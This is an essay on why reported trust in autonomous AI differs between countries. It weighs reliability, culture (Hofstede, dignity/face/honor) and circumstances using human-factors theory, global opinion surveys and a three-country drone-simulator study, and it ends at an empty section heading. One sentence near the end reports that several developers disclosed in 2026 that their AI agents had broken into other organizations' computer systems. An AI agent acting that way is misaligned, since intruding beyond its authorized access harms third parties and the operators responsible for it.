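# Trust in autonomous AI across countries: does it follow reliability or culture?

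## What calibrated trust means and how countries can be compared

Autonomous AI systems carry out tasks or reach conclusions with little human direction, such as picking out targets in a drone's camera image, answering questions about the news, or driving a taxi. Reported trust in these systems varies widely between countries, and is generally higher in those the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies than in those it classes as advanced. One possible reason is that the systems work better in some places than in others. Countries also differ in culture, income, institutions and how much experience people have with the technology.

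Why trust differs between countries matters for how fast people take up a technology and for oversight legitimacy, meaning whether the public accepts those who supervise AI (the descriptive sense) and whether they deserve that acceptance (the normative sense). It also matters for AI assurance, the testing, auditing and certification meant to give others justified confidence in a system. If good test results raise trust in one country but not in another, a certificate recognized by both will not produce confidence in both.

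### Trust, reliability and reliance

The vocabulary comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, when operators follow a machine that is wrong, and "disuse" for underreliance, when they reject or neglect one that is right. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

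Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, here a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behavior of acting on a system's output without checking or overriding it. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it, either because there is no time to engage it or because they are confident flying by hand. Researchers therefore measure trust by asking people and reliance by watching them, and the two measures can differ.

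Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly, for a stated task, place and language. The place matters because it affects how often a warning is correct. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rarely the condition they want to detect occurs. Suppose an alarm catches 99 of 100 real faults and also sounds in 1 of every 100 cases where nothing is wrong. In a place where 1 case in 20 is a real fault, about 84 of 100 alarms are correct. Where 1 case in 1,000 is a real fault, only about 9 of 100 are. Users in the second place who ignore the same device have correctly learned that most of its alarms there are false.

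People also differ in their propensity to trust, which is their general readiness to trust automation before they meet any particular machine. This is distinct from trust in one system, since a person may think well of automation but badly of the navigation software in their own car. The questionnaire in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, has one nine-item scale for propensity and another for trust in a specific system. Participants fill in the first once, at the start of an experiment, and the second repeatedly as their experience grows. People with a high propensity to trust are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. That was one condition of one study, but it is a reason not to assume that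 a trusting population is careless.

Good trust matches a system's capabilities, which Lee and See call calibration. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use a separate term, resolution, for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A plainer name for this is responsiveness, or how much trust or reliance changes for a given change in reliability. Fully calibrated trust has the right level and changes by the right amount when reliability changes. It should also be specific to the function and the moment, since a system may be excellent on a motorway and poor in snow.

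### An invented example

Suppose researchers ask people in two countries how many times out of 100 they expect each of two versions of a system to be right. The researchers know the true figures.

| | Trust when the system is right 90 times in 100 | Trust when it is right 60 times in 100 | Average error | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 60 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Country B | 50 | 20 | 40 points | 30 points |

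Country A's average error is a quarter of B's, so A looks better on the usual measure, but its trust has responded less to the fall in reliability. Reliability has fallen by 30 points, while trust has fallen by 10 points in A, a responsiveness of one third, and by 30 in B, a responsiveness of one. People in B are consistently 40 points too pessimistic.

A straight line fitted to each country's answers puts A's trust at 40 plus a third of the system's reliability, and B's at reliability minus 40. A's exact match at 60 is just the point where its line crosses from distrust of more reliable systems to overtrust of less reliable ones. People in A would still expect a system that is right only 30 times in 100 to be right 50 times. People in B miss out on much of the help they could get from a system that is right nine times in ten, while people in A are slow to notice when a system goes bad. Which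 failure does more harm depends on the task. Telling people in B that their trust is 40 points too low could correct it, but people in A would have to learn to tell good systems from bad.

Readers of an ordinary opinion survey have neither the true figures nor a second version of the system to compare. They know only that the average answer was 70 in A and 50 in B. A's 70 is distrust if the system is right 90 times in 100 and overtrust if it is right 50 times. The people of A and B may also have had different systems in mind, and most surveys ask for agreement on a scale from "not at all" to "completely", which does not translate into a rate of correct answers. A national average can also hide individual errors. If a system is right 70 times in 100, and half the population expects 100 while the other half expects 40, the average is exactly right although everyone is wrong by 30 points. To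 learn about calibration, researchers need a measured reliability for the same task and place, and to learn about responsiveness they need at least two levels of it.

### Three explanations

If a real gap in trust between two countries follows local reliability, people who encounter the same system with the same error rate should come to trust it about equally wherever they live, once they have seen it work. Trust should be lower in places or languages where the system makes more mistakes, and it should rise after the system improves.

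If trust instead follows cultural disposition, differences between countries should exist before anyone has used the system. They should persist when reliability is equal, and among people with similar incomes and experience of technology. Culture might also affect how trust responds to experience, so that people in one country forgive an error that lowers trust for a long time in another.

Trust may instead depend on people's circumstances: their income, the benefit they expect, the institutions behind a product, and their exposure to it. If so, nurses in two different countries should be more alike in their trust in AI than a nurse and a farmer in the same country, and trust should shift within a few years if jobs, laws or habits of use shift. Lee and See support the role of institutions by pointing out that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation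 behind the role. They also hold that trust depends on people's views of how a system works and why someone built it, as well as on its performance. A record of few errors may therefore do little to reassure a person who suspects the builder's motives.

The second and third explanations are hard to separate. Lee and See report that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. They classify this as an effect of culture, in the sense of a group's long experience, but it is equally good evidence for exposure. They also cite a finding that differences in social trust between countries account for over 64% of the variance in internet adoption. Countries with high social trust tend to be rich, so we can't tell from this finding whether disposition or wealth explains the difference in adoption.

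### Theories of culture

Most cultural accounts of trust in machines borrow from Geert Hofstede, who in the 1970s analyzed more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that he struggled for a long time to make sense of individuals' answers and found patterns only when he compared country averages. Those patterns became dimensions on which each country is scored from 0 to 100. Three of them recur in research on automation. Power distance is how much people accept that power is unequal. Uncertainty avoidance is how much unknown situations make people feel threatened. Individualism is how much people look after only themselves and their close family, rather than belonging to strong groups that protect members in return for loyalty.

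Chien and colleagues applied these dimensions to machines. Where power distance is high, they reasoned, people may treat an automated recommendation as they would an instruction from a superior, and so trust it quickly, but be slow to restore trust after a violation. They expected much the same of collectivist societies. Strong uncertainty avoidance should matter most when a system is unreliable in unpredictable ways. The scores they used for the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, where they ran an experiment with simulated drones, were these:

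| | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance | Individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 46 | 91 |
| Taiwan | 58 | 69 | 17 |
| Turkey | 66 | 85 | 37 |

The United States, Taiwan and Turkey fall in that order on both of the first two dimensions. If trust rose or fell in the same order, it would fit either dimension, and comparing only these three countries could not show which dimension explains it.

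A newer theory sorts cultures by where a person's worth comes from. Leung and Cohen set out its three "cultural logics" in *Within- and between-culture variation* (2011). Under the dignity logic, worth is internal and nobody else can take it away. Under the face logic, worth depends on how others see a person's conduct within a stable hierarchy, and people are expected to be humble and preserve harmony. Under the honor logic, worth is partly internal and partly based on reputation, which people must claim and defend. Researchers usually place dignity cultures in Western Europe and North America, face cultures in East Asia, and honor cultures in the Middle East, Latin America and around the Mediterranean.

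Chien and colleagues expected people in dignity cultures to trust machines as they tend to trust other people, until given a reason not to. In their account, institutions in face cultures monitor conduct, so people can deal smoothly with each other without much trust, while people in honor cultures start out wary, watch for betrayal and forgive slowly.

The two theories sometimes conflict, even within the same study. Chien and colleagues expected high power distance and collectivism to slow the recovery of trust after a failure. They describe face cultures as high on both, yet they predicted that operators from a face culture would recover their trust fastest because they would keep seeing the machine as an authority. Either result would have had some support in the theory, so this is a weaker test of culture than it looks.

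### Country scores and individual people

The main objection to explaining a person's trust by a country's score comes from Hofstede. His dimensions describe societies, and applying them to individuals is what sociologists call the ecological fallacy. Answers to survey questions that correlate across national averages usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate in the opposite direction. Turkey's high score on power distance is therefore no evidence that a given Turkish driver defers to authority, let alone to an autonomous car.

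In support of this objection, *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. With that split, if values follow a bell curve and two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of all national averages, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country will outscore one from the lower-scoring country about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people*, which calculated scores for 44,000 individuals in 54 countries, also found a large overlap between nations, though it maintains that national culture still serves as a kind of codebook for everyone in a country. Taras and colleagues concluded that it may make more sense to speak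 of the cultures of professions, of social classes, and of free and oppressed societies, which favors the explanation from circumstances.

Researchers can avoid the fallacy by comparing only national averages with national scores. But each country then counts as a single observation, and the scores may correlate with other national characteristics. Hofstede notes that individualism correlates with national wealth, so a link between individualism and distrust of AI might be a link between wealth and distrust. Timing can help distinguish culture from other explanations. In Hofstede's account, children learn their basic values before the age of ten and national cultures take generations to change, so a gap that opens or closes within five years is hard to attribute to culture.

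The scores are also less reliable than their two-digit precision suggests. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that The Culture Factor, the consultancy associated with Hofstede's framework, replaced its individualism scores in October 2023 because of concerns about the accuracy of the originals. Minkov and Kaasa (2021), in *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, found that uncertainty avoidance did not emerge from large samples in many nations, and called its logic flawed. However, FORRT's *Culture and Organizations*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2014, in which new survey data from 25 European countries and Israel correlated with Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance at 0.81. The dimension may therefore be of some use within Europe, but this result gives little support for using it to compare the United States and Taiwan.

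Classifying countries by dignity, face and honor has somewhat better support, with exceptions. Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face...*, asked 5,064 students in 24 nations to describe the people around them. In 22 of 29 samples, the strongest logic was the one that earlier research would suggest. But the Turkish students scored face highest, and students in both American samples, in Iowa and South Carolina, scored honor highest. Turkey and the United States are two of the three countries that Chien and colleagues chose as prototypes, Turkey for honor and the United States for dignity. The result does not overturn the classification, because the Turkish sample had only 96 students and the study measured each logic with only one question. Smith and colleagues prefer to say that every group contains all three logics and that groups differ in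 how often situations evoke each one.

### When the same answer means different things

Researchers have to establish that a gap between countries exists before they explain it. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when the same score means the same thing in every country. In a simple model, a person's answer is a baseline, plus a slope multiplied by the person's real trust, plus random error. The slope is how strongly the question picks up trust, and the baseline reflects influences on the answer that are unrelated to trust. Researchers need equal slopes in both countries to compare how trust changes, and they also need equal baselines to compare levels of trust. Equal baselines are the harder condition to meet.

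People in different countries use survey scales differently, which distorts the baselines. In some countries people tend to agree with whatever statement a researcher gives them, and in others they keep to the middle of the scale. In data from Smith and colleagues, the average answer to three questions together ranged from 3.43 in one sample to 4.90 in another on a six-point scale, although the questions described quite different ways of living. They corrected for this by rescaling each person's answers around that person's own average, and then rescaling again across samples. The corrected scores show only how strong each logic is relative to the others. A trust survey can use the same method if it also asks about unrelated matters. Rescaling trust questions only against each other would erase the overall level of trust, which is what most people want to know.

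Full invariance across many nations is rare. Smith and colleagues did not achieve it for any of their measures, and they note that even well-established personality tests fail the strictest checks. Researchers who compare fewer countries can do more to make their measures comparable. Chien and colleagues developed their scales with samples from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, because earlier measures of trust in automation were based mostly on American respondents.

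Responsiveness has an advantage here. If everyone in a country adds half a point out of politeness, subtracting their trust in a poor system from their trust in a good one removes it. B's constant shortfall of 40 points in the invented example might just reflect a modest way of answering. But people who avoid both ends of a scale will seem to respond weakly, like the people of A, however closely their trust follows the machine's performance. Watching what people do with a system avoids these problems of wording, though people also rely on systems for reasons other than trust.

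### The case against calibration as the goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to judging trust by how well it matches reliability. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The tool is right and the hiker trusts it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the tool's reliability perfectly, but we can learn almost nothing from that match about whether the decision was good.

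Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, one can list the options and possible outcomes, and the probabilities are known or knowable. In a large-world problem, some of the outcomes, or even the present situation, cannot be known. They argue that calibration belongs to small worlds because it assumes that someone can say which outputs were correct, that this standard does not change while people use the system, and that the goals and alternatives are already settled. In a large world, an AI system may change what its user wants, and with it the standard for judging the advice. Following a recommendation is also only one way to cope with uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or called someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI tools help people work out what they are deciding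 and how to decide it.

They accept calibration for well-specified problems, and they do not hold that trust is irrelevant. Many problems are well specified. A third party can check whether a drone's software has marked the right object, or whether a chatbot has reported a news story accurately. Large decisions also contain small ones. The hiker needed more than the length of the path, but a false length would not have helped, and someone who cannot tell a reliable map from an unreliable one is badly placed to reason about larger questions.

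Benk and Sokol also consider a reply from decision theory, that calibration only needs a better formal definition. They answer that the formal definitions assume known utilities and an optimal benchmark, and so apply only once someone has settled what the problem is. This objection matters when comparing countries, because people in different places may want different things from the same machine. If passengers in one city judge a robotaxi by its crash rate and residents of another judge it by the jobs it removes, low trust in the second city need not be an error about reliability. The critique applies most strongly to surveys that ask whether people trust "AI" in general, since nobody can measure how often AI in general is right.

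## Global surveys of how far people say they trust AI

The evidence that people in emerging economies trust AI more comes mainly from opinion surveys. The most detailed is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by a University of Melbourne team with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

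### How the Melbourne team measured trust

The team recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country from online survey panels and matched the samples to official figures for age, gender and region. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a national percentage is about three points either way, so chance cannot explain the larger gaps between countries.

Gillespie and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. They used seven questions to ask how willing people were to rely on a system's output, share personal information with it, or trust it. They counted anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" as trusting. In Lee and See's model, this willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude.

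Each person answered questions about one randomly assigned kind of AI. Of those asked about AI in healthcare, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 44% for generative AI such as chatbots, 42% for AI in hiring and promotion, and 45% for AI in general. The most and least trusted applications were ten points apart, while the most and least trusting countries, Nigeria and Finland, were 54 points apart. This would make sense if the questions mostly measure people's general propensity to trust, and only to a small extent their judgment of a particular kind of system.

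Across all countries, more people agreed that AI systems are technically capable, for example that their output is accurate (65%), than that they are safe and ethically sound (52%). The gap appeared even in Egypt, where trust is very high, with 83% agreeing that the systems are accurate and helpful and 72% that they are safe and secure. In Finland, about half agreed that they are accurate and helpful, and about a third that they are safe and secure.

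### The income pattern and its exceptions

The table gives the share of people in eleven of the countries who were willing to trust AI and the share who intentionally used it at least every few months.

| Country | IMF group | Willing to trust AI | Use AI regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Emerging | 79% | 92% |
| India | Emerging | 76% | 92% |
| United Arab Emirates | Emerging | 65% | 91% |
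| Norway | Advanced | 54% | 71% |
| Hungary | Emerging | 54% | 50% |
| Singapore | Advanced | 50% | 73% |
| United States | Advanced | 41% | 53% |
| Poland | Emerging | 41% | 69% |
| Lithuania | Advanced | 34% | 69% |
| Japan | Advanced | 28% | 50% |
| Finland | Advanced | 25% | 55% |

Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia account for much of the gap. Without them, the average for emerging economies falls from 57% to 50%. Gillespie and colleagues adopted the IMF's grouping after they saw a pattern in their data, so the gap is an observation rather than a confirmed prediction.

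The IMF's groups also don't match income closely. The World Bank, which sorts countries by income per head, classes the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Hungary and Chile as high-income, so two of the six most trusting countries are rich.

Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* compares polling by the research company Ipsos with GDP per head, adjusted for local prices, and finds that people in poorer countries are generally more optimistic about AI. In every country below $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were rich ones, such as the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Singapore was the exception, as it was both wealthy and strongly optimistic.

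In the Melbourne data, Norway, Spain and Israel, like Singapore, are advanced economies where about half of people or more trust AI. Norway's result is the hardest to explain. The country resembles its Nordic neighbors in income, institutions and culture, yet 54% of Norwegians were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% of Danes, 36% of Swedes and 25% of Finns. The Baltic states also differ from one another, with 47% in Estonia and Latvia and 34% in Lithuania.

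Trust in AI was 68% in China, 44% in South Korea and 28% in Japan. Researchers usually class East Asian societies as face cultures, but a cultural theory that puts all three in one category cannot explain the 40-point difference between China and Japan.

### Trust, concern and excitement in other surveys

Surveys published in 2026 found that worry about AI is more common in rich or Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in Pew Research Center's survey of 37 countries, concerns were especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in these countries were also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs. In Ipsos' 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America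 were more likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. In a 15-country poll from June, people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, with the most negative views in the United States and Canada (GZERO Media, 2026).

Global surveys give conflicting results on whether the world as a whole is hopeful about AI. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings in 34 of them. Pew's results from the year before appear to show the opposite. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report that a median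 of 34% of people across 25 countries were mainly concerned, while 16% were mainly excited. Concern outweighed excitement in every country except Israel and South Korea.

Differences in question wording could produce this contradiction even if opinions don't differ. Pew asks people whether they feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup tested a similar question, which asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that Gallup dropped it because participants resisted the choice. One woman in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup's final questionnaire asks about each feeling in a separate yes-or-no question.

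Suppose that of 100 people, 30 are only hopeful about AI, 20 are only worried, 40 are both but lean towards worry, and 10 are neither. If a survey asks about each feeling separately, more people report hope (70) than worry (60), but if it asks which feeling is stronger, 60 choose worry and 30 choose hope. A pollster could truthfully report either result. Mixed feelings are common enough for this to matter. Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally widespread and that often the same people feel both.

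Countries also rank differently when surveys ask about concern instead of trust. Brazil ranks ninth of 47 for trust in the Melbourne study, but Pew Research Center lists it with the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece as a country where about half of adults are mainly concerned. South Korea ranks 25th for trust, yet it had the lowest concern in Pew's survey, at 16%. The same contrast appears within the Melbourne data, where 75% of Brazilians were worried about AI and 75% of South Koreans were excited about it, so differences in sampling are probably not the main reason. People can rely on an AI system and still fear its effects on society, or look forward to it without being ready to depend on it.

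The Melbourne figures on emotion suggest that countries differ more in optimism about AI than in worry about it. In emerging economies 82% were optimistic, compared with 61% in advanced economies, a gap of 21 points. The gap in worry was only 8 points, with 56% worried in emerging economies and 64% in advanced ones.

### Institutions, benefits, use and training

To find out what goes with trust, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each of several factors predicts trust while taking the others into account. The larger the coefficient, the stronger the link:

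| Factor | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|
| Belief that current laws make AI safe, and confidence in the organizations that develop and use it | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge, skill and training in AI | 0.11 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 |

Together these factors accounted for 79% of the variation in trust between people. After controlling for trust and the four factors, living in an emerging economy added little to acceptance of AI, a separate measure of approval, with a coefficient of 0.03 at most. This suggests that people in emerging economies accept AI more mainly because they have more confidence in institutions and expect more benefits.

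The result favors the explanation from circumstances, but less strongly than one might conclude from the 79% figure. Saying that you are confident technology companies will develop and use AI in the public interest is almost the same as saying that you trust AI. The same people also answered all the questions in one sitting, so a habit of agreeing would raise both their reported confidence and their reported trust. Gillespie and colleagues themselves warn against inferring cause and effect from the model.

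National comparisons partly support the idea that institutions influence trust in AI. People in Norway and Singapore trust AI more than people in most rich countries do, and most are confident in their government's own use of it. But in Spain and Hungary, trust in AI is above 50% even though at least half of people lack that confidence in their government.

Trust in AI is lower in richer countries, but across the whole Melbourne sample, people who placed their household in a high income group were twice as likely to trust it as those in a low one. If wealth itself made people wary, the richest individuals should trust AI least. Inferring individual attitudes from the country pattern would be the ecological fallacy that Hofstede warned about.

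Expected benefit could explain both patterns. In the Melbourne study, 90% of people with high incomes expected benefits from AI, compared with 74% of those with low incomes. So did 90% of people in emerging economies and 79% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more where it fills a gap, for instance where doctors are scarce. Economics Observatory, drawing on a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, suggests that people in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernize industry and make up for missing skills, while more people in richer countries do the service work that generative AI can automate. The worker study could not easily test these ideas. People who already trust AI are also likely to expect more from it, so trust may come before the expectation of benefit.

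Experience with AI is not a fully convincing explanation for trust in it. In the Melbourne data, individuals who use AI more also tend to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.48. Across the 47 countries, the correlation between national figures for trust and regular use is about 0.86. But Hungarians trust AI more than Lithuanians do and use it less, and the high usage figures for emerging economies may not represent their whole populations.

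Other data suggest that AI use is higher in richer countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, contrasts the Melbourne results on AI at work with data on whole populations, in which AI use rises with GDP per head. Microsoft estimates cited by Economics Observatory put AI use at under 30% in Denmark and around 35% in the United Kingdom. The Melbourne figures are higher, at 57% and 52%, partly because they include people who use AI only every few months. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup also found many daily users in wealthy countries where people were fearful about the future, a combination Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". If use is higher in rich countries, then more use goes with less trust at the national level, and experience cannot explain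 why poorer countries trust AI more.

Half of respondents in emerging economies reported some education or training in AI, compared with about a third in advanced economies, and people with training were almost twice as likely to trust it. This link is also hard to interpret, because people who are already enthusiastic about AI may be more likely to take courses. Respondents in emerging economies were more likely to know that social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI (70% against 61%), so ignorance alone does not seem to explain the high trust in this sample. In the general population, however, Pew Research Center found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI.

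### Why people in India might defer to AI

Large surveys measure average levels of trust but give few reasons for them. Kapania and colleagues explored possible reasons in an earlier study of India, a high-trust country. Their 2022 paper drew on interviews with 32 people and a survey of 459, in which about 79% accepted decisions made by AI. They argued that people treated AI as an authority without requiring adequate evidence of what the systems could do. They described four attitudes behind this: faith in the systems, forgiveness of their errors, self-blame when something went wrong, and gratitude for the help.

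Forgiveness and self-blame would make trust both higher and less responsive to errors. People who think they typed the wrong question have no reason to trust a system less after a wrong answer. This fits the idea that culture affects how people react to errors. But everyone in the study was in India, so its results can't separate the effect of Indian culture from that of circumstances many countries share, such as a shortage of good alternatives. Opinion in India can also change quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who were nervous about AI products rose by 14 percentage points, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed, according to Stanford HAI.

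### Falling trust and improving models

The Melbourne team asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later. Comparing a country's results over time cancels out any constant tendency its people have to give high or low ratings.

Across the 17 countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 countries, most of all in Japan, from 43% to 21%, and in Brazil, from 67% to 53%. These percentages make the average change look larger than it was, since mean willingness on the underlying seven-point scale only fell from 4.3 to 4.0. Many people may have moved from "somewhat willing" to neutral.

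Trust fell over the same two years in which AI models became far more capable, so it did not simply follow their performance. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who used the new tools saw their limits, including invented facts, and became more careful. If so, trust fell because it had been too high. However, use of AI at work grew most in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, while trust fell most in Japan and Brazil. If exposure were the main cause, trust would probably have fallen most where use grew most.

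People's idea of AI may also have changed. When Gallup's interviewers asked people at the end of 2025 what AI meant to them, most of the answers were about chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. Respondents in 2022 could not have had ChatGPT in mind. The team left generative AI out of its comparison over time, but a person who answers about "AI in general" may still think of a chatbot. Someone who once pictured a reliable navigation app and now pictures a chatbot that makes things up could trust "AI" less, even if they judged both correctly.

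In other surveys, most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Pew's figures for American adults, reproduced in The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rising from 38% to 52% in that period. The share was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people whom AI products make nervous rose from 39% to 52% over the same period and was again 52% in 2025. Ipsos describes little movement since. Concern did not fall back during three more years of rapid improvement in the models.

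Two surveys show opposite trends in how people weigh the benefits of AI against its downsides. In the Melbourne data, fewer people than in 2022 thought that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, and in Brazil the share fell from 71% to 44%. In the Ipsos data, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, with gains of 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. Changes in the list of countries Ipsos surveys cannot explain the gains within Germany and France. The wording of the questions may contribute to the difference, since "risks" may make people think of harm to society, while "drawbacks" of a product may suggest inconvenience to its user.

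Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people excited about AI rose from 57% to 75% in South Korea and fell from 58% to 35% in France. The same models were on sale in both countries, although prices, news coverage and jobs differed. Opinion changed too fast for a shift in culture to explain it, but culture may still affect how people respond to the same event.

Comparing trust before and after widely reported failures would be a sharper test of whether trust responds to reliability. Between July and October 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. It is not yet known whether these disclosures changed trust across countries. Ipsos published its report on 2 June and Pew surveyed Americans on 22–28 June, both before the disclosures. Pew and Gallup published their 37-country results in September, but fieldwork for international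 surveys often ends months before publication, so people may have answered before the disclosures. Researchers would need to repeat an earlier question in the same countries, and preferably ask about agents separately from other AI.

### Who answers, and how they understand the question

Online panels represent poorer countries less well because internet users there differ more from the rest of the population. Gillespie and colleagues report that their samples in emerging economies contained too many university graduates, and that those in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the population. They add that online respondents in such countries also tend to be younger and richer. In their data, young, educated and well-off people trust AI more, so the survey probably overstates trust in emerging economies.

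The differences between countries remained after the team controlled for age and education. These controls make a graduate in Lagos comparable with a graduate in Helsinki, but they don't account for people whom the panels never reach. Suppose the panels represent 60% of adults in emerging economies, and 57% of those adults trust AI. The true average would be as low as the 39% in advanced economies only if no more than 12% of the remaining adults trusted it. Panel bias could therefore explain a considerable part of the gap, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it.

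The comparison could also be distorted if people in emerging economies tend to agree with more survey statements. This tendency cannot explain the whole difference in attitudes, because it would raise reported worry as well as optimism, and people in emerging economies reported less worry. Subtracting worry from optimism removes any tendency that raises both equally, and leaves a balance of plus 26 points in emerging economies and minus 3 in advanced ones. The tendency could still inflate the trust figures, because a higher answer to any of the trust questions meant more trust.

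Translation presents further problems. The Melbourne team had professionals translate the questionnaire and others translate it back into English, and checked that the questions within each scale gave consistent answers. These steps catch mistakes but do not establish measurement invariance, because questions can give consistent answers within every country even if equally trusting people score higher in one country than in another.

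Gallup prepared for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, by interviewing 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about how they understood draft questions. Lau and Nugroho report that an abstract definition of AI, as technology that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, was more confusing than helpful. The final version lists common uses and names specific tools, with examples chosen for each country. Familiar examples make the question easier to understand, but people in different countries may be judging different products as a result. Gallup asks about attitudes only if people have heard of AI. This avoids meaningless answers, but in countries where few people have heard of AI, the results describe only a minority.

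None of these surveys measured reliability, so Finland's 25% may be too low or Nigeria's 79% too high. Differences in performance probably don't explain the gap, since language models work less well in some languages spoken in high-trust countries. But respondents in Nigeria may mostly use AI in English, and for tasks it does well.

Reported trust in AI is also an uncertain guide to how much people rely on it. In the Melbourne study, 53% of employees said they trusted AI at work, yet 66% of those who used it said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Evidently, at least some people who say they do not trust AI rely on it anyway.

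## One drone simulator in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

In 1997 Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt surveyed airline pilots in many countries about cockpit automation and found national differences in attitudes even where the aircraft were similar. This is hard to explain if trust only follows reliability. But pilots in different countries also have different training and work under different airline rules, and a survey of attitudes doesn't show what they do in the cockpit. A better test is to give people in several countries the same system with the same error rate and record how they use it.

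Chien and colleagues ran such a test in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, which they used as examples of dignity, face and honor cultures, respectively. They published the main results in 2018.

### The target finder

In each country, 120 university students supervised five simulated drones flying to suspected targets. When a drone arrived, the student saw a low-resolution image and decided whether it contained a particular object. They could then attack or declare the scene safe, but before choosing they could press a "Check" button, which showed a sharper picture after three seconds. The simulator then showed whether the decision was correct. The students also had to keep the drones from colliding or entering hazard areas, so every check took time away from another task.

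An automated target finder helped by putting a colored border around the image. With a red or yellow border it also drew a box around the suspected target. Chien and colleagues made two versions of it, which differed only in how often the yellow cue was right:

| Cue | Meaning | Right in the better version | Right in the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Target likely | 80% | 80% |
| Yellow | Target possible, less certain | 80% | 20% |
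| Green | Target unlikely | 80% | 80% |
| Overall | | 80% | 60% |

Each student used only one version, in two ten-minute sessions after 20 minutes of training. The drones flew twice as fast in one session as in the other. The researchers told everyone that the automation was fairly but not perfectly reliable, so students could learn which version they had only by using it. Because nobody switched versions, the experiment compares people who had the better version with people who had the worse one. It does not show how quickly a person loses trust when a familiar system gets worse.

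### Trust in phones and trust in the target finder

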